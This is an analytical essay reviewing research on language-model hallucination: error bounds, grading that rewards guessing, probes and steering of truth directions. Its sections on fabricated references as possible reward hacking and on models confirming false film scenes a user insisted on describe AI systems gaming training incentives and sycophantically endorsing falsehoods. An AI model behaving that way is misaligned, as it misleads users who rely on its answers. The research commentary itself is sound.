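In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that pretraining leads to such errors even if every sentence in the training data is true.

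Their proof compares writing an answer with judging one. Suppose a test contains a half-and-half mixture of valid statements, drawn from the training distribution, and random errors. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The theorem is

err ≥ 2 × err(judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

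Here err is the chance that the model writes an error, err(judging) is the share of the test it gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between how often the model produces statements above the threshold and how often the training distribution does.

The proof covers the two ways to fail the test. If the model accepts an error, it must give that error a probability above 1/|E|, so it will sometimes write the error too. If it rejects a valid statement, it gives that statement too little probability, so other statements get more. Little of this extra probability can go to other valid statements below the threshold, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. Unless the model is badly calibrated, most of it therefore goes to errors.

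A birthday absent from the model's training data illustrates the formula. There is one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the threshold is 1/364. Without information about the birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold, and so classifies them all as wrong. The right date makes up half the test, so err(judging) is 0.5. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 = 0.9973, and the model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 0.9973 to four places.

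Suppose the model always replies "I don't know", which counts as valid, while the training data always gives a date. The model's only statement above the threshold never appears in the training data, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that this model makes any errors. Its limit applies to models that answer about as often as their training data does, rather than to models that may abstain.

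Pretraining pushes models towards a small δ, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can undo this. Kalai and colleagues cite GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They note that a system made of a database and a calculator could avoid hallucinating by answering a fixed set of questions and declining all others.

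### Facts that appear once

A method from Alan Turing estimates how much is missing from a training set. Suppose a very large collection of sentences gives people's birthdays, and 20% of the sentences are about someone who appears only once. The chance that the next such sentence is about someone new is then also about 20%. A calibrated model that supplies a date for each of these new people will nearly always be wrong, so its overall error rate should be at least about 20%. The model may have memorised the birthdays that appear once, but their number indicates how many birthdays it has never seen.

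The exact bound for N training examples is

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of examples whose fact appears once. The third term makes the bound weak for small collections. With s = 0.20 and a million examples, the guaranteed error rate is under 8%, even with perfect calibration. With 100 million examples, it is 18%.

The result also assumes that the facts follow no pattern, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that questions have the same distribution as the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect real conditions to produce more errors, but a different distribution of questions could produce fewer. If users mostly ask about famous people, the error rate on their questions could be well below s.

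Missing facts can't explain every error either. Models often invent references, even though books and articles usually appear in many places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the published version of the paper, that a neural network may be a poor way to store titles. A simpler example of a poor model is one that predicts each word from only the previous two. It can't tell "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence about a man, so if "her mind" and "his mind" are the only choices, it must be wrong at least half the time. The paper also lists distribution shift and false training data as causes. This makes the account broad, but calling a network a "poor model" does little to explain why it invents references.

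### Grading that rewards a guess

The second half of the argument concerns why hallucinations survive later training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, which is more than abstaining earns. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers choose data and methods that raise their models' scores, so such tests can favour models that guess.

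Two OpenAI models show what accuracy leaves out. These are their results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini, although o4-mini gave almost four times as many wrong answers. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower because it abstained on some questions it could have answered correctly.

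They propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. If a wrong answer loses L points, answering is worthwhile when the chance p of being right satisfies p − (1 − p)L > 0, or p > L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, answering is worthwhile only above 75% confidence.

In February 2026, they tested whether different scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard. Each model answered a question twice, then abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. Each cell gives the score without the safeguard, then with it, when the question did not mention the scoring:

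| Model | Accuracy | Score with one point off per error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

A developer who cares only about accuracy would reject the safeguard. With an open rubric, the safeguard improved the scores at every penalty, including zero. But at zero penalty the models picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining, so they were using a different method.

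Telling a model the stakes was also not enough to make it cautious. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard. They would have done better by declining every question.

This experiment shows which methods a score favours, but it does not measure how much hallucination the scores have caused. OpenAI accepts in its web summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate*, that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Kang and colleagues provide more direct evidence from fine-tuning experiments, where the same model learned to guess or to abstain on unfamiliar questions depending on the reward for abstaining.

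Evaluation has changed a little since the 2025 preprint. Kalai and colleagues point to Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which includes a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Under this score, guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence, a threshold that will suit only some uses. They also note that accuracy is often still the headline result for SimpleQA, although its designers intended otherwise. The paper acknowledges that open rubrics have a drawback too, since people rarely state a penalty when they ask a chatbot something.

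### Objections to the argument

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that incentives can't remove hallucination because it follows from the design of the transformer. A transformer must always produce another token, so in their view it never chooses between guessing and withholding an answer. They also hold that its probabilities reflect patterns in text rather than knowledge or ignorance, so it has no basis for deciding when to abstain. They propose an external "Licensing Oracle" that checks each claim against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails the check.

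The first part of this objection is weak because "I don't know" is also a series of tokens. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce it, but deny that the model can detect when it is appropriate. Kang and colleagues' results contradict this, since their model learned to abstain more often as questions became less familiar. The default-refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku is another example of an internal signal that affects abstention. An external database can catch errors about the facts it contains, but its success doesn't show that the model has no useful signal of its own.

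*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a position between the two, arguing that other limits make some errors unavoidable and incentives amplify them. Kalai and colleagues' own theorem and grading argument together imply something close to this.

Another difficulty is how to define truth. *Innovation* (2026) explains that the theorem developed from a 2024 framework by Kalai and Vempala, which defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training documents can produce. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it states something true that Wikipedia doesn't contain. The 2025 version avoids this by defining valid statements separately, but it then has to assume that the training data contains no errors, so it doesn't formally account for a model that repeats a common myth.

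*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested the incentive idea on references. It followed three families of open models through four stages of training, from base model to final release, using 900 questions about law, medicine and other research. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones, and some had none. For questions with obscure sources, the estimated share of replies with a fabricated reference rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% in final releases.

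Across all questions, asking for references raised fabrication from 34% to 74% in models with post-training but lowered it from 9% to 1% in base models. Longer answers don't fully explain the increase, because a prompt that asked for a thorough answer without mentioning sources led to much less fabrication. The low rates for base models are less impressive than they look, because one of these models gave a reference in only 5% of its replies and so had few opportunities to invent one.

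The details don't clearly support the reward explanation. Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure sources, but found no significant sign of this. Most of the increase in fabrication came during fine-tuning on example answers, before any training on preferences or rewards. Naboulsi concludes that ordinary instruction-following could explain the results and that a proper test would have to vary the reward during training.

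### False answers that look like recall

The theorem treats a model as a set of probabilities, so it doesn't show whether true and false answers come from the same internal process. For *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), Cheang, Chan and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual statements each to complete, and looked for evidence inside the models. One example is "Barack Obama was born in the city of", which a model may complete with "Chicago". He was born in Honolulu, but his name often appears with Chicago, and the same association would give the right answer to a question about where he worked. If a model instead writes that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, it probably hasn't learned to associate her with any city.

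Cheang and colleagues separated these errors by blocking later tokens from attending to the subject's name. They then used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error *associated*, and otherwise *unassociated*. Llama produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Mistral's numbers were similar.

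Associated errors made up only 16% of Llama's errors, but they were much more common for well-known subjects. Among the subjects with the most Wikipedia page views, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. Among those with the fewest views, the figures were 1% and 94%. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, associated errors will be a larger share of the errors they see.

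Inside the model, associated errors looked like correct recall. The subject's hidden states were about as large as for correct answers, and about as much information flowed from the name to the point where the answer begins. For unassociated errors, this flow was weaker. The hidden states just before the answer were also more similar to each other, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 at layer 25, compared with about 0.2 for both correct answers and associated errors. This may be because the wording of the question influenced these states more than the subject did.

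Part of this resemblance follows from the sorting method, which defines associated errors as those that depend heavily on the subject. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, but treat their tests on other parts of the model, where corrupting the hidden states of the subject's name strongly affected both correct answers and associated errors, as independent confirmation. The confirmation is only partly independent, because the information in those hidden states reaches the answer through attention. If blocking attention to the name changes a model's answer, corrupting the name should change it too.

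The detection results are more informative. Cheang and colleagues trained detectors on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one type, then tested them on 200 of each. These are the AUROCs:

| What the detector uses | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
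| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Although the sorting did not use page views, they separated unassociated errors from correct answers almost as well as the hidden states did. These detectors may therefore be responding in large part to how well known the subject is. For associated errors, page views and the model's own confidence did no better than guessing.

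The hidden states still contain some information about associated errors, since an AUROC of 0.69 is well above the 0.5 expected by chance. It is too low for a reliable detector. The results support the paper's claim that internal states *mainly* reflect recall, but not the stronger claim that they contain no information about truth.

Training a model to refuse had the same problem. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions that had led to unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that type. It declined questions that had led to associated errors about as often as those it had answered correctly (28% and 29.5%). When it was trained to decline questions that had led to associated errors instead, it declined only 33% of new questions of that type.

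### Factual errors and creative stories

*Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* compares false answers with invention that users want. It derives a creativity vector from stories that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B wrote from 50 sets of three words, such as "petrol, diesel, pump". One prompt asked for an unconventional story and ruled out the obvious plot, which for these words was filling up at a petrol station. Another asked for a straightforward story using the same words. The hidden states were averaged over each story, and the creativity vector is the creative average minus the straightforward one.

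The hallucination vector is the average for the models' own wrong answers to 500 trivia questions minus the average for their right ones. The models were not told to make anything up, which avoids a weakness of persona vectors.

The two vectors had a cosine of about 0.7 in both models. The control was a sentiment direction computed from film reviews. The creativity vector's cosine with this direction was only −0.07 in Llama, but −0.46 in Qwen. The sign is arbitrary because it depends on whether positive reviews are subtracted from negative ones or the reverse. Unrelated directions in such a large space should have a cosine near zero, so Qwen's vectors seem to overlap partly for reasons unrelated to creativity or truth. Llama therefore provides clearer evidence of a specific link.

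The next table shows how much steering along the creativity vector changed the models' trivia accuracy and their stories. "Surprise" is a measure of how much a story's meaning changes from one sentence to the next:

| Measure | Away from creativity | Unaltered | Towards creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, trivia accuracy | 54.2% | 50.2% | 44.0% |
| Llama, surprise | 0.039 | 0.051 | 0.057 |
| Qwen, trivia accuracy | 50.0% | 45.0% | 33.8% |
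| Qwen, surprise | 0.058 | 0.079 | 0.083 |

The effect also worked in the other direction, though less consistently. On a task where the model lists unrelated words, steering Qwen towards factual answers lowered its score from 68.1 to 60.7, and steering it away raised the score to 70.6. Llama's score hardly changed.

Any disruption to the model could lower accuracy, so the gains in accuracy are better evidence of a shared process, but they are only four or five points. Even when creativity was turned down enough to make the stories noticeably flatter, both models still got nearly half the questions wrong. The tendency to invent may contribute to factual errors, but it can't explain most of them.

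A second experiment in the study looked at individual parts of the models, either attention heads or quarters of a feed-forward block. It identified the ten parts in each model whose replacement with their average output reduced creativity most. Several of these replacements also raised trivia accuracy more than replacing random parts did. In one case, Llama corrected its answer about the planet with the largest volcano from Venus to Mars. In another, before the replacement, Llama had described a film when asked for its Canadian release date. Some of the gain may therefore come from models answering more directly, not from inventing less.

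### What a shared process leaves open

Hallucinations can be detectable even if models have no dedicated mechanism for producing them. A model may use the same process to answer questions about Barack Obama and Brenda Johnston but have much less information about Johnston, and this difference is enough for a detector to reach an AUROC of 0.93. Without a dedicated mechanism, detectors would work by recognising conditions in which errors are common, such as an obscure subject, and would fail when a false answer arises under the same conditions as a true one.

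Hallucinations may still be controllable even if they come from the same process as correct answers. A developer can leave that process unchanged and act on its output, for example by making the model abstain when its answers are inconsistent. This can also withhold correct answers, but how many is a practical question outside the scope of the theorem.

Experiments can test whether the theorem is relevant to real models, though they can't refute the theorem itself. If the share of facts that appear once in the training data did not predict hallucination rates across topics, the theorem would explain little about real models. Kalai and colleagues report that follow-up work by Miao and Kearns largely supports the predicted relationship. Developers could test the grading argument more directly by training copies of one base model with different penalties for wrong answers. If the copies hallucinated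 equally often, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

The claim that there is no separate process would be wrong if researchers found an internal signal that distinguishes associated errors from correct answers to the same types of question about equally well-known subjects. The signal would have to work on new datasets, and removing it would have to prevent the false answers without affecting correct ones, abstentions or creative writing. Chen, Quan and colleagues came closest with the neurons they linked to fake references, but their result is based on few references, and they did not test whether the neurons also affect creative writing.

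## Whether the errors called hallucinations are one kind of thing

A model that fails a reworded algebra problem could have given the correct answer, but when a model names the manufacturer of an invented medicine, there is no manufacturer to name. If both errors are one kind of thing, we would expect a remedy for one to help with the other, a detector trained on one task to work on another, and different researchers' scores to improve together.

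### What the model could have answered

*HACK* tests what a model knows by asking it each trivia question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. It counts the model as knowing the fact if all six answers match the reference answer, and as lacking it if none do. Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between, and the study excludes them.

It then asks the known questions again under different prompts. Some tell the model to be accurate. Another describes Bob, a weak student who needs only half marks on a hard test, and includes deliberate spelling mistakes. When told to be truthful, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

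Across three models, such errors despite knowledge occurred on 4–6% of known questions in TriviaQA and 7–14% in Natural Questions, another general-knowledge set. The content of the prompt made little difference. Gemma 2 9B failed on 4.0% of known TriviaQA questions when told to be truthful and on 4.2% with the story about Bob. The prompts in the knowledge test also included three solved examples, while the later prompts included only one. Some of the errors may therefore be on questions that the model would get wrong after almost any change to the prompt.

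The published figures also allow a rough count of how common each type of error is. For Llama 3.1 8B, using the study's most natural prompts:

| Type of error | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never right in six tries | 7,356 | 14,739 |
| Right in all six tries, then wrong under a new prompt | about 825 | about 745 |

Errors on facts the model seems to lack make up 90% of all errors on TriviaQA and 95% on Natural Questions. These shares are approximate because answers had to match the reference exactly and the model had at most five tokens, which left little room to decline. A question can also be in the first row because the model has firmly learned a myth, so even that row probably mixes different causes.

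### Steering the two types of error

*HACK* uses steering to check how it sorted the errors. For each type of error, it computes the mean shift in the 48 attention heads that best separate right answers from wrong ones, then subtracts that shift while the model answers new questions. Steering corrected 13–21% of the errors made despite knowledge of the fact, depending on the model and prompt, but only 5–7% of the errors on facts the model seemed to lack.

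This is good evidence that the labels capture a real difference in what information the models have stored, but weaker evidence that the errors arise in different ways. The model had already answered every question in one group correctly under the original prompt, and had never answered any question in the other group correctly. Returning to that prompt would probably correct nearly all the errors in the first group and almost none in the second, but that would not prove there are two mechanisms. Steering likewise cannot supply a missing fact, whatever caused the error.

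Other results suggest that the errors models make despite knowing the answer have something in common. The questions that caused these errors overlapped by only 9–16% between models, and by 29–47% between prompts for the same model. Yet a probe trained to recognise the errors under one type of prompt lost less than five points of accuracy under another. The probe was trained and tested on the same dataset and answer format, so this doesn't show that it would work on a different task.

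### Certain and wrong

*HACK* also sorts errors by how certain the model is. It measures certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and *semantic entropy*, which is low when repeated answers mean the same thing. For each measure, it sets the threshold that best separates wrong answers from right ones. On average, the model's certainty was above the threshold in between 9% and 43% of the errors it made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model, dataset and measure.

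Instruction tuning seems to raise the probability that a model assigns to these errors. In the base version of Mistral 7B, about 20% of them had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while in the instruction-tuned version about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Methods that make a model abstain when it is unsure therefore miss many of these errors, even if they do well on average.

The study treats confident errors despite knowledge as a distinct type, partly because they recur. On Natural Questions, the confident errors that Llama made under two different prompts overlapped by 26%, compared with 5% for random samples of its errors. But this could happen even if all the errors were of one type and differed only in confidence. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.9 is more likely to remain the top answer when the prompt changes than one with a probability of 0.4. The overlap shows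 that confident errors are not random noise, but we don't need a separate cause to explain it.

### Falsehoods a model rejects until a user repeats them

A user's insistence can also make a model get things wrong that it knows. *What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,000 popular films and 1,000 novels. Each model first wrote two true and two false statements about a film, then was asked which were true when shown the same statements without labels. Finally, a user in a conversation with the model described the two false statements as favourite scenes.

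These are the results for films. The middle column gives the share of a model's own statements that it later labelled the same way, leaving out replies of "I don't know":

| Model | Labelled consistently | Accepted the false scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.9% | 13.3% |
| Grok 4 | 97.1% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 93.4% | very few |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 91.7% | 64.6% |

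Consistency on the labelling task poorly predicted whether a model would accept false scenes in conversation. Claude was slightly less consistent than Gemini but accepted very few of them, while Gemini accepted more than half. Gemini praised one user for choosing a nonexistent scene from the Indian film *3 Idiots* and explained why it was so satisfying. Most of the falsehoods that models accepted were ones they had written as false and later labelled false.

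Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent record of the truth. If a model wrongly labelled a real scene as false, accepting it later would be a correction, not a failure. Such mislabelling is unlikely to explain the gap between Gemini and Claude, since the models mostly agreed about which statements were true.

In a simpler test from the same study, the user asked, "what about the scene with the Hitler reference?", and then repeated the suggestion more explicitly. GPT-5 confirmed such a scene in 67.9% of films, although scripts and subtitles suggest that only 11.6% contain a reference to Hitler. It had accepted only 13.3% of the false scenes it wrote itself. A model can reject a false plot point by recalling the plot, but ruling out a passing reference to Hitler takes information about the dialogue that a plot summary doesn't provide. The same kind of pressure may therefore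 override a model's knowledge in one conversation and succeed in another because the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

A cautious model can also be inaccurate in such a test. Claude Opus 4 confirmed a Hitler reference in 9.2% of films. If 11.6% of films actually contain one, as estimated, it must have missed or denied at least a fifth of them.

### Questions that never enter an attack study

The main attack studies also deal with errors despite knowledge. Yao and colleagues, Liang and colleagues, and Sharma and colleagues all count an attack as successful only if the model first gave a correct or faithful answer. This is sensible, since an attack can't be credited with an error that was already there, but it excludes invented answers about facts the model lacks.

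A high attack success rate therefore shows that rewording easily makes a model fail questions it can otherwise answer, but it is little evidence of how often the model makes up answers it doesn't know. A developer could make a model far more robust to rewording without changing how it responds to questions about unknown people or medicines.

Gao and colleagues selected almost the opposite kind of error for their neuron study. They trained their classifier on wrong answers to questions that a model got wrong ten times out of ten, and *HACK* would classify such questions as ones where the model lacks the fact. Part of the disagreement between the adversarial view and the view that hallucination has its own mechanism may come from studying different errors.

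The distinction between errors from ignorance and errors made despite knowledge favours combining two of the views. The adversarial view fits errors on questions that a model can answer under another prompt, and the unfamiliar-input view fits errors on facts it never learned. *HACK*'s counts suggest that errors from ignorance are much more common on ordinary trivia. Neither view explains why a model repeats a myth it has learned thoroughly, and neither fully explains why some models give in to a user when others don't.

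### A probe for each task

Errors with different origins could still produce the same pattern inside a model. If they do, a probe trained on one task should detect errors on another. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues tested this on seven datasets in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025). Three of the datasets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) mostly test factual knowledge. The others cover reading comprehension, biology and two levels of school mathematics. Their main model, Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and a language model marked the answers. They then trained a linear probe to predict the marks from the hidden state at the end of each answer.

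The probes transferred between the three factual datasets, but performance dropped sharply for most other pairs of datasets. The cosine similarity between the probe directions was above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but below 0.5 for most pairs. Cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.59 with transfer, so it accounted for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

"Orthogonal" in the title is an exaggeration for this model. Unrelated directions in a space of this size have a cosine close to 0, so a cosine of 0.3 or 0.4 would be considerable overlap. Azizian and colleagues report lower values for their other models.

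They also trained probes with an L1 penalty, and most pairs of tasks shared less than 15% of the hidden-state numbers that the probes used. This is weak evidence of separate signals, because when several numbers carry the same information, training with an L1 penalty keeps an almost arbitrary subset of them. This happened in the replication by Cavus and colleagues.

In the multi-task experiments, a probe trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh itself. Combining separate probes for the six datasets in the best possible proportions didn't close the gap. But a single probe trained on all seven did only slightly worse on each dataset than a probe trained on that dataset alone. So one linear direction could work for every task in the study, as long as its training data included all of them.

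### How a probe can miss a general direction

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can have a general direction for truth even if a probe trained on one type of truth fails on another. They propose that some directions in a model separate true from false statements across all types of truth, some across a few types, and some for only one. A probe trained on one type will mix these directions together.

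A small example shows how this could happen. Suppose each hidden state has three numbers, and each number varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. In task A, a false answer raises the first number by 1 and the second by 3. In task B, it raises the first by 1 and the third by 3. The first number is the general signal, but a probe trained on either task gives three times as much weight to the number that only works there. The cosine between the two probes is 0.1. If the random variation follows a normal distribution, the AUROCs are:

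| Probe | On task A | On task B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Trained on B | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Trained on both | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| First number only | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A probe trained on both tasks does well on both, and the first number alone works as a signal everywhere. The tasks therefore have something in common, although someone who saw only the first two rows might conclude otherwise.

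The results of Ying and colleagues follow this pattern. They wrote sets of true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgments. They also collected cases in which Llama 3.3 70B changed its answer to a science or mathematics question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Probes trained on one of the five types mostly worked on the others, but reached an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the cases of agreement. A probe trained on all five types and the cases of agreement worked on all of them.

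These cases of agreement resemble the conversations in which Gemini and DeepSeek accepted false scenes. This dataset counts an answer as a lie because the model changed it to suit the user, which isn't quite the same as the answer being false. That difference may explain some of the failed transfer. Chat training seems to have made errors that please the user less like ordinary false statements. Probes trained on the types of statement other than ethical judgments reached 0.74 on agreement in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, but only 0.62 in the chat version.

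### Whether joint training finds anything general

A probe trained on every task may succeed even if the tasks share no signal. If we delete the first number from the example, the two tasks have no signal in common, and a probe trained on one scores 0.50 on the other. But a probe trained on both still scores 0.93 on each, because it adds the two directions. Similarly, when Azizian and colleagues added up the weights of their seven separate probes, the sum did about as well as a probe trained on all seven datasets.

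Ying and colleagues have further evidence that directions differ in how general they are. They repeatedly found a direction that worked on all their data, removed it, and searched again. The first direction classified 85% to 100% of examples correctly, depending on the type. After removing the general directions and those shared by several types, they found directions that worked well on one type and hardly better than guessing on the rest. This is convincing evidence that task-specific directions exist. The general directions are harder to interpret because, as Ying and colleagues suggest, each could be a sum of specific ones.

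Their steering results suggest that the general direction does not underlie the model's errors. On 1,024 factual questions, they measured the log-probability of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. Steering the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, along task-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and steering it along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, since a change of 0.07 alters the odds by about 7%, but steering along a direction that underlies the errors should have improved the model's answers.

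The study also offers an explanation for which probes transfer. In place of the ordinary cosine, it uses

w_A·Σw_B / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)],

where w_A and w_B are the weights of two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. This measure explains 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The improvement is real, because the ordinary cosine counts thousands of dimensions in which the hidden states hardly vary.

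However, the near-perfect fit doesn't explain why some probes transfer better than others. The formula is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B was trained for that task and is almost always right, any probe whose scores closely match B's must also do well, so the measure only summarises how well a probe transfers.

The low cosines between datasets in the mean-shift study by Lee and colleagues don't prove that the signals were unrelated. But they also found failures when they transferred directions, and those results still stand.

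### Truth in a statement, truth in an answer

A direction can also depend on the layer where researchers look for it. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four small models. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect from layer 4. But when they tested the probes from layers 4 to 10 on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the AUROC was close to 0.

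An AUROC of 0 means that the probe scores every false statement above every true one, so its signal is reliable but reversed. The early layers may represent whether the city and the country belong together, which matches truth in a plain statement and is the opposite of truth after "not". By the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement. A researcher who tested only layer 7 would have concluded that truth has no common direction. Tests on a middle layer alone would not have revealed the reversal.

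Poulis and colleagues also tested probes on harder statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by a list of five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on these statements, although a probe trained on such statements reached 0.82. In arithmetic, a probe trained on sums with one operation transferred poorly to sums with two, and one trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three. For the longest sums, the model may not have worked out whether the statement was true, in which case no probe could recover the answer.

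Yet at layer 25, the probe for one-operation sums transferred very well to facts about cities, with an average AUROC of 0.96. This seems to conflict with Azizian and colleagues' finding that mathematics probes didn't transfer to factual questions. The likely reason is that Poulis and colleagues gave the models finished statements to read, while Azizian and colleagues tested the models' own answers. A model may represent the false statements "37 + 15 = 53" and "Paris is in Australia" in much the same way, even though its own errors in long calculations may arise quite differently from its errors in recalling dates.

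Hallucinations are a model's own answers, so the study by Azizian and colleagues is the more relevant of the two. The transfer results favour the view that hallucination is ordinary prediction going wrong, since errors look different on different tasks. The results are evidence against a single mechanism for all hallucinations, but a narrower group, such as short factual answers, could still share one, since the probes transferred reasonably well within that group.

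### When the same answer counts as both success and failure

The two main types of hallucination can also conflict. As *HalluLens* describes it, *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) is a test set with three parts. In one, the passage lacks the answer. In another, different documents support different answers. In the third, the counterfactual part, the passage contradicts common knowledge, and models often answer from what they learned in training instead.

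Sharma and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both used the counterfactual part, but with opposite scoring. Suppose that a passage states that the Moon is made of marshmallows, and the question is what the Moon is made of:

| Answer | Sharma and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Marshmallows | Faithful | Over-compliant |
| Rock | Unfaithful | Not over-compliant |
| Unable to answer | Unfaithful | Not over-compliant |

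If a model answers 100 such questions and follows the passage in 70, it is 70% faithful under one scoring and 70% over-compliant under the other. Suppose a developer then finds a control that makes the model rely more on its own knowledge, so that it follows only 40 of the passages. Both scores fall by 30 points. Gao and colleagues would call the drop in over-compliance an improvement, while Sharma and colleagues would call the drop in faithfulness a serious increase in hallucination.

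A better control wouldn't solve this, because one score improves only when more answers follow the passage and the other only when fewer do. Gao and colleagues found that turning down their "hallucination neurons" generally made models less likely to follow the false passages. Under Sharma and colleagues' scoring, switching off these neurons would therefore make models hallucinate more.

The two studies also used different answer formats. Gao and colleagues had models choose from a list of options, so each answer had to match either the passage or the real world. Sharma and colleagues let models answer freely, so a model could say that the Moon is made of marshmallows according to the passage but is really made of rock. Most readers would accept this answer as both faithful and true, and a careful judge could too. The conflict is unavoidable only when the model has to give one answer without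 saying which source it is relying on.

The conflict also does not arise when the passages are accurate, as in a set like ANAH-v2, because a model that follows them more closely should become both more faithful and more factual. The counterfactual passages show that the control adjusts how much the model relies on the text, but results from accurate passages alone could make it seem to reduce both types of hallucination.

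The problem also appears outside this test set. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* that making models more factual can make them less faithful to their context. This matters to anyone who wants a model to summarise documents accurately, including those that contain mistakes.

The scoring conflict shows that factual errors and unfaithful answers can't be a single quantity, though it doesn't favour any of the four views. Liu and colleagues propose that test designers state which source takes precedence. This would prevent the same answer from counting as a success in one study and a failure in another.

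### An experiment that could decide

The studies so far usually change several things at once. When a probe trained on trivia fails on mathematics, the reason could be the subject, the length of the answer, or the way the error arose. To separate these, researchers could use one model and one format, such as short factual answers, and sort the questions by what the model knows, as *HACK* does. They could then collect wrong answers from four situations:

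- plain questions about facts the model lacks
- reworded versions of questions it can answer
- questions it can answer, with a user who insists on a falsehood
- questions it can answer, with a false passage and an instruction to rely on its own knowledge

Each group of errors would need a matching set of correct answers from the same situation, about equally well-known subjects and given with similar confidence. Otherwise a probe could succeed by detecting obscure names or low confidence.

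The researchers would train a probe on three of the groups and test it on the fourth, leaving out each group in turn. Leaving a group out is essential because a probe trained on all four could succeed by adding separate directions together. They would also steer the model along the direction learned from three groups and compare the effect on the fourth with that of random directions. Steering would succeed if the model abstained when it lacked the fact and answered correctly in the other groups.

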